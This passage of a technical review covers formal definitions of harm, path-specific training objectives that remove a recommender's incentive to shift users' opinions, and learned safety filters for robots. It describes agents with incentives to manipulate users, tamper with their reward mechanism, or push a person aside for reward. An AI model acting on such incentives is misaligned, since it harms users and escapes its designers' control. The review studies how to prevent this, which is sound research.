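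These percentages look large partly because the harm was so small to begin with. With the paper's parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg works out to about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points, so lowering the dose by 2 mg required a weight as large as 100.

A risk-averse objective also led to lower doses, since outcomes vary more at higher ones. Richens and colleagues then imagined a population whose outcomes vary less as the dose rises. In that population, the risk-averse dose was less effective and more harmful than the dose with the best average effect.

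### Harm along one causal path

The formula still gives the wrong answer in cases of pre-emption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. In the default case, where Alice doesn't steal them, Eve does. Bob loses his clubs either way, so the formula gives a harm of 0.

Richens and colleagues handle this with path-specific harm, which counts only the effects that occur along chosen paths in the causal model. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, by taking his clubs, and indirectly, by leaving Eve nothing to steal. To measure the direct harm, they change Alice's action to the default but keep Eve's actual action. Eve did not steal anything, so Bob would have kept his clubs. The clubs are worth 1 to him, so the harm is 1.

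The formula does not determine which paths to count. Richens and colleagues compare two stories that have the same causal model. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice can't reach Bob, so she shoots him to spare him the pain. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by robbing him but not by shooting him. To match these judgements, Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the robbery and the total harm for the shooting. They argue that "did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous until someone specifies the kind of harm. That is a fair point about language, but an agent can't apply the definition until someone tells it which paths to count. Some designers build a choice of paths into the agent's objective from the start.

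### A rival definition with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues wanted a definition that settles such cases without choosing paths. They use actual causation, a formal account of when one particular event caused another. The simplest test is whether the outcome would have been different without the event. Their version, due to Halpern, also lets the tester hold some other facts fixed as they actually were. Batman was already dead when the cannonball hit, so the cannonball did not kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman survives, so the heart attack caused his death.

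They replace the default action with a default utility d, which is the level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms her if it meets two conditions:

- Her actual utility is below d.
- Taking this action instead of some alternative caused the actual outcome instead of a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not really have left her worse off once nothing is held fixed.

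The default utility determines when failing to benefit someone counts as harm. If Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, he is not below his default without them, and nobody has harmed him. But if he is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every season, going without them puts him below his default. Similarly, leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

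Their central example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. It will hit the other car in 8 seconds, but it is designed to give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The car therefore steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob mildly. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him severely. Suppose the outcome is worth 1 if Bob is uninjured, 0.5 if his injury is mild and 0 if it is severe.

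Beckers and colleagues take 1 as the default utility, so Bob's utility is below the default. The car never hit the stationary car, and one can hold that fact fixed. Bob would then have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence, so steering into the fence caused a mild injury instead of none and harmed him. But the harm is not strict, because doing nothing would really have led to the worse crash. The manufacturer can therefore admit the harm and still argue that it was justified.

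Bob objects that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle. If we add "alert Bob" as a third action and assume he is right, the harm becomes strict.

Richens and colleagues' formulas apply directly to this car, although their paper does not discuss it. If the default is doing nothing, the total harm is max(0, 0 − 0.5) = 0, and the car has given Bob a benefit of 0.5. If the avoided collision is held fixed, the direct harm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

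| Alternative to hitting the fence | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Total harm 0, direct harm 0.5 | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Alerting Bob, who would have escaped | Total harm 0.5 | Strict harm |
| Alerting Bob, who would have crashed | Total harm 0 | Harm, but not strict harm |

Much the same disagreement can therefore be expressed with either definition, but neither is enough to resolve it, because it depends on what Bob would have done in those 8 seconds and on whether the car should have given him the chance.

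Each group has found cases that are a problem for the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a standard, reliable drug to a patient who turns out to have a rare allergy. If standard practice is the default action, the doctor has followed the default, and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and that the natural default here is giving no drug. Beckers and colleagues answer that this leaves no rule for choosing the default.

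Richens and colleagues object to the rival definition with the example of a soldier drowning in a river while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The rival definition allows one to hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, so the officer's decision counts as causing the death and harming the soldier, even though nothing the officer did could have saved him. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that theories of actual causation have not fully solved such cases and may need extra rules about what is normal.

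Beckers and colleagues also disagree with Richens and colleagues about whether harm is a moral idea. If a thief takes money from Bob's account and a colleague reimburses Bob, Beckers and colleagues find no harm, since Bob ends up with the money he should have. Richens and colleagues think the theft is harmful whatever happens afterwards. Beckers and colleagues reply that this confuses harm with blame, because a forest fire can harm people even though it can't be blamed.

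Checking for actual causation may also be too slow for an agent that has to score many possible actions. It can mean trying every combination of facts to hold fixed, which is likely to take time exponential in the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most useful models to have few variables. That seems reasonable for a court or regulator reviewing one accident, but less so for a household robot choosing its next move.

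### Degrees of harm

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend their definition to amounts. If an action caused outcome o instead of outcome o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

where u is the person's utility. The total harm is the largest such value over all alternatives. The minimum with d means that nobody counts as harmed by missing out on something better than the default. For Bob's car, the harm is min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5.

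This gives different numbers for the two treatments from those of Richens and colleagues. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and find that treatment 2 harms every patient it kills, or 20% of patients, including those the disease would have killed anyway. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die after it but whom treatment 2 would have cured, or 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients.

They object that if "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Under their own definition, leaving patients untreated harms the 46% who die but would have survived with at least one of the treatments. The objection is strong against an agent that only minimises harm, but weaker against the objective that Richens and colleagues propose, which still ranks treatment 2 above no treatment unless λ is above 3.

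Minimising expected harm can also conflict with people's preferences. Beckers and colleagues consider a driverless car that can travel at the speed limit, with a one in a million chance of a fatal crash per trip, or at 80% of the limit, with half that chance. If death is bad enough, minimising expected harm favours the lower speed, but most people prefer the higher one. To match this preference, Beckers and colleagues weight each probability with a function that can treat very small chances as zero. This may describe how people think, but a designer trying to prevent rare disasters is unlikely to want an agent to ignore small probabilities.

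They add up the individual harms when an action affects many people, and impose an extra penalty if a named group suffers much more than average. They also consider a hospital that could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs. They take everyone's current state of health as the default and conclude that killing him harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody. This conclusion requires the patients' default to include the decline they already face. If their default were staying alive, refusing the operation would harm all five.

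### What data can show about harm

All these calculations assume a known causal model. A clinical trial can't supply one, because it gives each patient either the treatment or the alternative and never shows what the other would have done for the same person. The shelf beside the railway line had the same problem. If Y₀ and Y_a are a patient's outcomes without and with treatment, with 1 for survival, the trial limits the probability of harm only to a range:

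max(0, P(Y₀ = 1) − P(Y_a = 1)) ≤ P(Y₀ = 1, Y_a = 0) ≤ min(P(Y₀ = 1), P(Y_a = 0))

For treatments 1 and 2, this range runs from max(0, 0.5 − 0.8) = 0 to min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2. Even a perfect trial could not distinguish the two treatments. The harms of 0 and 0.1 come from the description of how each treatment works, not from trial data.

One reply is to add assumptions. If a treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it, its harm is 0. If a patient's outcome with treatment is independent of the outcome without it, the harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Each assumption fits the recovery data for either treatment, so doctors would have to justify their choice from biology. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) divides earlier work into methods that restrict which variables can affect which, and methods that restrict the form of the equations. *CAFE* (2026) restricts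 the equations, and proves that individual counterfactual outcomes are identifiable within a limited class of models whose equations must be continuous and meet other conditions.

The aripiprazole result also depends on such an assumption. In that model, the random variation unrelated to the drug is the same for a patient at every dose, so it cancels out in comparisons between doses. The trials could not test this, because no patient took two doses at once.

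Another reply, suggested by Richens and colleagues, is to replace the harm in the agent's objective with its upper bound. The agent then never exceeds the ratio of harm to benefit that the designer allows, even if the worst case is true. But treatments 1 and 2 both receive a harm of 0.2, so the agent is again indifferent between them, although the definition was motivated by the difference between them.

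Researchers are trying to make the bounds tighter and easier to compute. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) seeks the tightest bounds that the observed data allow. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers software that limits the answers an expert can choose from. The software causes harm when an expert who would have been right without it gets the answer wrong. Existing data are enough to estimate the average harm under some assumptions, but only to bound it under others. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on the harm a decision would cause according to an AI's own internal model.

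Critics in medical statistics doubt that individual counterfactuals are worth using. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that a positive lower bound is enough to establish harm, then proves that the lower bound is positive in exactly the cases where an analysis based only on interventions would also find harm. In the formula above, for example, the lower bound is positive only when the treatment lowers the survival rate, which any trial would show. This argument is convincing if the question is whether the data prove that a treatment harms people. But a designer who wants the agent to avoid harm that the data can't rule out still needs the upper bound.

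*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) adds that the bounds remain uninformative for continuous outcomes, even with extra information about each patient, and that ranking treatments by harm can produce cycles. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient, and higher scores are better.

| Patient type | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
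| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Switching from treatment C to B makes one type of patient, a third of the total, worse off and helps the rest. The same is true of switching from B to A, and of switching from A back to C, which completes a cycle. A single fixed default prevents such cycles because each treatment then gets one score. The paper instead proposes "interventionist harm", which never requires two outcomes for the same patient.

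### Choosing the utility and the default

Both definitions are task-agnostic in the sense that the same formulas apply to a thief, a self-driving car and a drug dose. But they require someone to decide what the affected person values and what to compare her situation with. Beckers and colleagues note that one might use a parent's utility function instead of the child's to judge whether the parent harms the child by refusing ice cream.

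Changing only the default can reverse a decision. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, medication keeps a patient stable, which is worth 0.5. Surgery cures the patient, which is worth 1, but carries a risk of death, which is worth 0. Suppose the risk is 10%. If the default is full health, medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.1, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.05, so medication is now less harmful.

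The need for a utility function is a bigger obstacle for side effects. Designers turned to impact measures because they could not write down everything people care about. If the utility function leaves out the vase, breaking it counts as harmless under either definition. If the function includes everything they care about, an agent that maximised it would already avoid breaking the vase in most cases. A definition of harm lets designers give more weight to losses the agent causes than to those it fails to prevent, but they still have to tell the agent what counts as a loss.

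## Objectives that ignore chosen causal paths

Both definitions of harm need a number for how well off the affected person is, and sometimes nobody can supply one. For example, a company may not want its recommender system to change users' political opinions, but it can't say which opinions they should hold. Researchers at Oxford and DeepMind have proposed a training objective that doesn't require ranking opinions, because it doesn't count the clicks the system would gain by changing them. Path-specific harm measures damage along chosen causal paths, and this method similarly counts reward only along chosen paths.

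### Reading incentives off a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph of a decision problem. It has decision nodes, where the agent chooses; utility nodes, whose sum the agent maximises; and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node marks a direct cause, while an arrow into a decision node marks something the agent can observe before it chooses.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to find out which variables an agent could use as tools. In one of their examples, a recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts D affect clicks U in two ways:

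D → U

D → O → U

The first path is harmless because people click on what already interests them. The second runs through the user's opinions O, which the posts can change.

The agent has an instrumental control incentive on O if, under every optimal policy, there is an alternative decision d for which

E[U(O_d)] ≠ E[U]

Both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes. O_d is the opinion the user would have formed after seeing d, and U(O_d) is the number of clicks a user with that opinion would give the posts actually shown.

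Koen Holtman gave a numerical example in the discussion under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021). A recommender picks a sequence of five posts, and the user leaves the site at the first one they don't click. Users click a post about cats with probability 0.5 and a post about pandas with probability 0.4, but anyone who clicks one panda post becomes so keen on pandas that they click every later one.

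Five cat posts get 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5⁵ = 0.97 clicks on average. Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2, because a user who clicks the first clicks them all. If the user's opinion of pandas could not change, the panda posts would get 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁵ = 0.66.

| Posts shown | Clicks, opinions free to change | Clicks, opinions held as they were |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

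The optimal policy is to show pandas. If we replace the user's opinion with the one they would have had after seeing cat posts, the clicks on pandas fall from 2 to 0.66. Because of this difference, the agent has, by definition, an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

Everitt and colleagues proved that one can check for such incentives from the arrows alone. In a problem with one decision, a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility node. No such path runs through the user's original opinions, because the posts can't affect the past.

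"Admits" means only that some set of equations with these arrows would produce the incentive. If panda posts barely changed anyone's mind, the arrows might stay the same while the incentive disappeared. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore uses such diagrams only to show that an incentive is absent. The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is.

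### Training on part of an action's effect

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state of an MDP into a robust part and a delicate part, Z. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action can easily push it into a bad state. The paper's main example is political opinions, which there may be no acceptable way to rank. Another is the market price of an asset, which may be illegal to move on purpose. A third is the mechanism that computes the agent's reward, since an agent that altered it might escape any penalty for doing so.

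The path-specific objective scores an action a by the return

U(a, Z_ā)

where ā is a default action and Z_ā is the course that the delicate variables would have taken after it. Farquhar and colleagues call this their "natural" distribution. In the panda example, training would go as follows:

1. Forecast the user's opinions after some default, such as posts that change nobody's mind. Here they stay as they were.
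2. For each sequence of posts, simulate the clicks of a user with those forecast opinions, whatever the posts would really have done to them.
3. Reward the agent for the simulated clicks. Cats now score 0.97 and pandas 0.66, so it learns to show cats.
4. Deploy the agent to real users, whose opinions remain free to change.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make the forecast. The most principled way is to simulate how the delicate variables would develop under a trusted policy. If the designer can't simulate the whole system, a rule of thumb for how these variables usually change may be enough. The crudest way is to freeze them at their current values. The forecast must not depend on the agent's present action, even indirectly, because such a dependence would restore the path the designer meant to cut.

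These forecasts resemble the baselines of impact measures, but the objective does not penalize the agent for departing from them. Even when the objective uses frozen values, the agent has no incentive to stop a user from changing their mind for other reasons.

Several earlier proposals are special cases of this approach. For example, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, which amounts to holding the user's opinions fixed.

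### The two experiments

In the 2022 paper's first experiment, an agent in a tiny world has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. The person's position is the delicate variable, and the objective freezes it at its current value. Under this objective, pushing the person doesn't clear the short path, so the agent takes the long one.

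Farquhar and colleagues also scored each agent with a penalty of 11 for pushing, which the agents never saw in training.

| Agent | Average return | Return with the hidden penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the agent sometimes pushes the person by accident. The frozen value is then "in the river", and the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, since the agent adapts to what has happened. But under this objective the agent would have no reason to pull the person out, even if it could.

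The ordinary agent also meets a formal test for intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes this test as asking whether the agent would accept a different policy if the agent's effect on a variable were guaranteed anyway. If the person were certain to end up in the river, the agent could skip the push and still earn 10, so it pushed them intentionally.

The second experiment used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks learned to predict which article each user would click. A click made that type of user more likely to return, and users became slightly more interested in whatever the system showed them. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful. This selection favoured networks whose users had become easy to predict.

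Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty as robust, because good service is an acceptable way to win loyalty. They then selected networks by how well each would have done if preferences had changed as forecast. Across 100 repetitions, all three kinds of forecast slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy. The trusted-policy forecast, which assumed random recommendations, did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

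The method removed the recommender's reward for changing preferences, but preferences in the simulation still drifted. Even completely random recommendations shifted them a little, and accurate ones shifted them faster because they showed people the same topics more often.

### Changes that earn the agent nothing

If the designer names both the vase and the eggs as delicate, the robot behaves wrongly in both cases. The robot's route affects both its reward and the vase, but the vase doesn't affect the reward. Keeping the vase whole in training therefore leaves the returns at 48 for the straight path and 46 for the detour, so the robot takes the straight path and breaks the vase. Breaking eggs, however, is how the robot makes an omelette. If the designer keeps them whole in training, no action produces an omelette and the robot never learns to cook.

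As with the vase, the agent gains nothing from most side effects. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) used the term "control incentive". Everitt and colleagues later changed it to "instrumental control incentive" to make clear that it excludes side effects.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a separate "impact incentive" that includes side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves it more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. A causal diagram admits an impact incentive whenever the variable and some utility node are both downstream of the decision. The vase meets this condition, and so do the user's opinions after the designer removes them from the objective.

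A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if the delicate variables are also stable, so that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, since people already encounter many attempts to influence them. But they warn that if the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them, a recommender that only tries to interest them will radicalise them too. Nobody has a general way to prove that a variable is stable, although one bad example is enough to show that it isn't.

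Impact measures have the opposite effect on incentives. Carey points out that a penalty on changed opinions adds a path from opinions to the agent's utility, which gives the agent an instrumental control incentive to keep opinions near the baseline. He thinks this is appropriate when the designer knows how the variable should behave, as with a recommender that suppresses content from outsiders trying to push users towards extremism. The same kind of incentive caused interference in the sushi world, so the designer needs to be sure that the change should be prevented. A path-specific objective avoids this risk, but it would not stop a robot from breaking a vase in its way.

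### Returns that no experiment can measure

The path-specific return describes a situation that never occurs, in which the agent's posts reach a user whose opinions developed as if it had shown something else. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify this return beyond a single time step. A post today may make a user more loyal tomorrow. Loyalty leads directly to more clicks, which should count, but it also exposes the user to more posts that change their opinions, which should not. The calculation must treat the same user as more loyal along the first path and no more loyal along the second. A simulator can compute this, but estimating it for real users requires extra assumptions. Carey cites Carroll and colleagues, who use one such set of assumptions to infer users' hidden opinions from gradual shifts in their behaviour.

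Armstrong and Gorman show that the problem can arise even in one step. In their example, software chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game and tries to get the players to buy expensive weapons. A player who loses to someone with a flashy mace comes to overrate the mace and buys one, although a cheaper longsword is just as good. The designer labels the player's ranking of the weapons "delicate" and holds it at its original value.

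However, the same match also teaches the player how to use a mace, and the designer has not named that knowledge as delicate. In the software's data, players who have learned about the mace always overrate it, so the ranking and the knowledge explain the purchases equally well. If the software's model attributes the purchases to knowledge, holding the ranking fixed changes none of its predictions, and the software keeps promoting the mace. More data of the same kind would not help, because no player in it would have the knowledge without the inflated ranking.

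Holtman replied that the designer could treat gameplay knowledge as delicate too, but that each further variable treated this way makes the software worse at selling anything, and with enough of them it would be simpler to pick opponents at random. Carey, Langlois and colleagues also suggested training the click model on only one post per user, so that earlier posts can't have changed anyone's opinions. Holtman thought this would work but would leave very little data to learn from.

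### What the designer has to supply

To use a path-specific objective, a designer needs a causal graph, a list of delicate variables, a default for the forecast and a way to observe the delicate variables. Observing them is hard when they are beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of which variables count as delicate a complicated ethical decision.

Once the designer has made these choices, much of the rule carries over between tasks, because the method cuts the arrows that lead into the delicate variables whatever the agent's reward is. A recommender could use the same protection for political opinions whether it promotes songs or news. But the list of delicate variables may have to change, since eggs could be delicate for a robot that cleans the kitchen but not for one that cooks in it. The designer still has to list things to protect, as with Weld and Etzioni's constraints, but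 doesn't have to say what state each should be in.

*MONA* (2025) cuts causal paths according to time, so nobody has to list the delicate variables. Its agent learns from the immediate reward for each action and an approval score that accounts for the longer term, but not from later rewards. Under Everitt and colleagues' test, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state, while this agent has one only on the state its action immediately produces. However, whoever gives the approval has to foresee each action's consequences, including accidental damage.

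The result of the graphical test also depends on how someone draws the diagram. Carey gives the example of a Q-learning agent, which estimates the Q-value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram's utility node is the real reward, the next state lies on the path to it, and the agent has an incentive to control that state. If the utility node is the estimated Q-value, which depends only on the present state and action, the next state is only a side effect. The agent behaves identically in both cases, and its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to its goal.

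Recent work partly automates drawing causal diagrams. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that adds a utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own, but the algorithm needs a causal graph and those contributions as input. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the graph can come from a standard template such as an MDP, from prior knowledge, or from an algorithm that learns it from data. Everitt and colleagues point out that some arrows follow from the system's design. For instance, the designer of a recommender knows that clicks determine its reward, but has to find out from users how posts affect their opinions.

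## Learning the model that predicts the effects

A causal graph shows which variables an action can affect, but a designer also needs to know how strongly and under what conditions. Most of the methods described so far get this information from a simulator or handwritten equations. A robot in a real kitchen instead has to learn a world model from recordings of earlier behaviour. This model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. If it wrongly predicts that an action will leave the vase intact, the rule lets the robot take that action and break the vase.

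### How a learned model goes wrong

Small errors accumulate over a long forecast. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.98, and one wrong step makes every later step wrong, a 20-step forecast is right with probability 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. The inaction rollouts described earlier are long forecasts, so they accumulate errors in the same way.

Planning makes the problem worse. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, notes that an optimiser can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the model mistakes 1% of harmful plans for harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent. A planner that considers 100 harmful plans has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one that looks harmless. If that plan is also the quickest, the planner will choose it.

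The model also has to extrapolate to unrecorded states, and recordings seldom include many accidents. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) explains that an accurate model requires experience of unsafe states, which a careful agent avoids. The paper's agent follows a plan only if the plan's estimated reward and safety are at least as good as those of a separately trained cautious policy. This worked well in simulation, but the agent has to learn those estimates too.

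A different problem arises when the recordings show what people chose to do, because their choices may depend on something the model can't see. Suppose a robot learns from 1,000 recordings of people driving a cart past a vase. Half the vases are heavy and half are light. The drivers know which is which and usually slow down for the light ones, but the weight doesn't show on camera.

| Vase | Fast passes | Vases toppled | Slow passes | Vases toppled |
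|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 450 | 9 | 50 | 0 |
| Light | 50 | 20 | 450 | 45 |
| All | 500 | 29 (5.8%) | 500 | 45 (9%) |

A robot that always drove fast would topple 2% of the heavy vases and 40% of the light ones, or 21% overall. If it always drove slowly, it would topple only 5%. Driving fast looks safer in the combined figures because of the hidden weight, which is called a confounder. It makes P(topple | fast), which the model has learned, differ from P(topple | do(fast)), which the robot needs.

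More recordings of the same drivers would not correct the model's error, and a test on new recordings of them would not reveal it. Wang and colleagues make a related point about video-generation models, whose realistic pictures may hide causal errors. The designer could add the vases' weight to the data, or remove the confounding by having the cart choose its speed at random, but with random speeds the cart would sometimes drive fast past light vases.

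### Actions that make failure unavoidable

Robotics researchers have done much of the work on preventing damage with learned models. They usually start with a failure set, which contains the states the robot must never enter. A margin function l(s) is negative inside this set and positive outside it. The safety value function then extends the margin into the future:

V(s) = min(l(s), max over a of V(s′))

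where s′ is the state that follows action a. V(s) is the worst margin the robot will encounter from s onwards if it does everything it can to stay safe. When V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Suppose a robot is rolling towards a vase at three squares per step. At each step it can change its speed by one, and then it moves. Let l(s) be the number of squares left before the vase, which becomes negative once the robot has driven through the vase. With four squares left, the robot can brake to a speed of two, then one, then zero. The gap shrinks from 4 to 2 to 1 and stays there, so V = 1. If the robot keeps its speed for one step before braking, the gap is 1 and it hasn't touched the vase, but even with full braking the gap then goes to −1 and −2, so V = −2.

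A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out. It predicts the next state and allows the action if V in that state is above a small threshold. Otherwise it replaces the action with the one that has the highest V, which here means braking. The filter is task-agnostic in the sense that V contains no task reward, so it can protect against the mistakes of any task policy, including a human operator.

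Unlike an impact measure, the filter requires the designer to specify the failures. It also has no baseline, so it tries to prevent failures no matter who causes them. If "no sushi on the belt" were in the failure set, the filter would make the robot keep the diner away from the dish.

### Safety filters inside a learned world model

A margin function for "the sweets have spilled" is hard to write, and equations for how a soft bag moves are harder still. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn both from data. An encoder turns camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the scene, and the world model predicts how this list changes with each action. People label images in which something has visibly gone wrong, and a classifier trained on the labels supplies l. Reinforcement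 learning inside the world model then approximates V, so this step doesn't require the robot to have any more accidents.

In a simulated test, a robot arm disturbed two blocks that later fell over. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks were down. The value function had already become negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

In the hardware test, a robot arm handled an open bag of Skittles. The experimenters trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 used random actions and 150 showed spills. They also deliberately trained a bad control policy. In its demonstrations, people lifted the bag by the closed end, but the opening was sealed on the inside so nothing could fall out. This hidden seal made a dangerous action look safe, much as the hidden weight did for the vases. With an open bag, the policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs. With the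 filter, it spilled them in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. A good policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs, with or without the filter.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one of them, it began to override the robot, but too late to stop the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the world model could not predict that they would move differently. This kind of failure is worrying for a rule meant to cover many situations, because the scene looks familiar and only the effect of the action has changed.

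### Treating uncertainty as danger

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show what can happen when a model has no data about a hazard. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had never entered a forbidden area. When they used the model to predict a drive into that area, the car in the prediction jumped to a safe place, so a filter built on this model would approve the drive.

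Their remedy is to count very uncertain predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much they disagree:

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks give the same wide range of outcomes, the world is probably noisy and u is zero. If each is confident but they contradict one another, u is large, which suggests that they lack data. The new margin is the smaller of l and κ(ε − u), where κ is a positive constant, so it becomes negative whenever u exceeds the threshold ε.

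In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The results cover 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and uncertain predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The uncertainty-aware filter halved the failures but overrode more than a third of all actions. In a Jenga test with a real robot arm, the experimenters replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, and this filter prevented more collapses than the older one.

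Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction, which picks a threshold by ranking scores from held-out data. This guarantees a limit on how often the filter flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but it does not guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a case where disagreement between networks didn't reveal a world model's errors. They trained the model on ordinary driving and then added a slippery patch that made the car go 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned from the same data, so they agreed on wrong predictions, and the disagreement score stayed low until the car crashed.

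Their own filter compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. From recent errors it computes a radius q, then replaces V at the predicted state ẑ with the worst value nearby:

V̄(ẑ) = min of V(z) over all z within distance q of ẑ

When the predictions are accurate, q is small and the filter rarely interferes. On the slippery patch, the prediction errors grew, V̄ fell, and the filter steered the car away in time.

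Cao and Bansal also compared four filters in 480 runs on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the earlier filters. The method starts with a wide radius to be cautious, but after that it responds only once it has seen an error, which is too late if the first error breaks the vase. It also offers no formal guarantee of safety.

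### Constraints chosen at run time

These filters have a fixed failure set, so protecting something new means training a new value function. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user specify the failure with a picture instead. For a robot sweeping chocolates across a table, the picture might show chocolates in a corner they should stay out of. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state z_c, and the failure set contains every state that is similar enough to it:

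F = {z : −sim(z, z_c) ≤ δ}

The threshold δ sets how close the robot may come. During training, Agrawal and colleagues use random images from the world model's own data as constraints, so that a single value function V(z; z_c) learns to handle all of them.

On a real robot arm, one such filter kept the chocolates out of the regions shown in the pictures while a person's recorded movements pushed towards those regions. It also detected a dangerous region between two that the experimenters had used for older, fixed filters, none of which detected it.

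This comes closer to one rule for many tasks, but it still depends heavily on what someone chose to measure. In a simulated driving test, a filter that used similarity between raw latent states misclassified 48% of unsafe states as safe, against 8% for the full method. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained an extra network to make similarity reflect the positions of objects, which required position labels. That network was trained to recognize when chocolates are in the same place, and there is no reason to expect it to recognize when two vases are equally broken. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the user's picture resembles something in the world model's training data, so a user can choose among the hazards in that data but can't specify a new one.

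### What the model leaves out

An encoder compresses a scene, and a filter can't react to anything lost in the compression or never recorded. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested two filters on a robot holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. Both were trained to lift the pan before it overheated. The filter with an ordinary camera failed in 17 of 20 trials, while the filter that also had an infrared camera lifted the pan every time.

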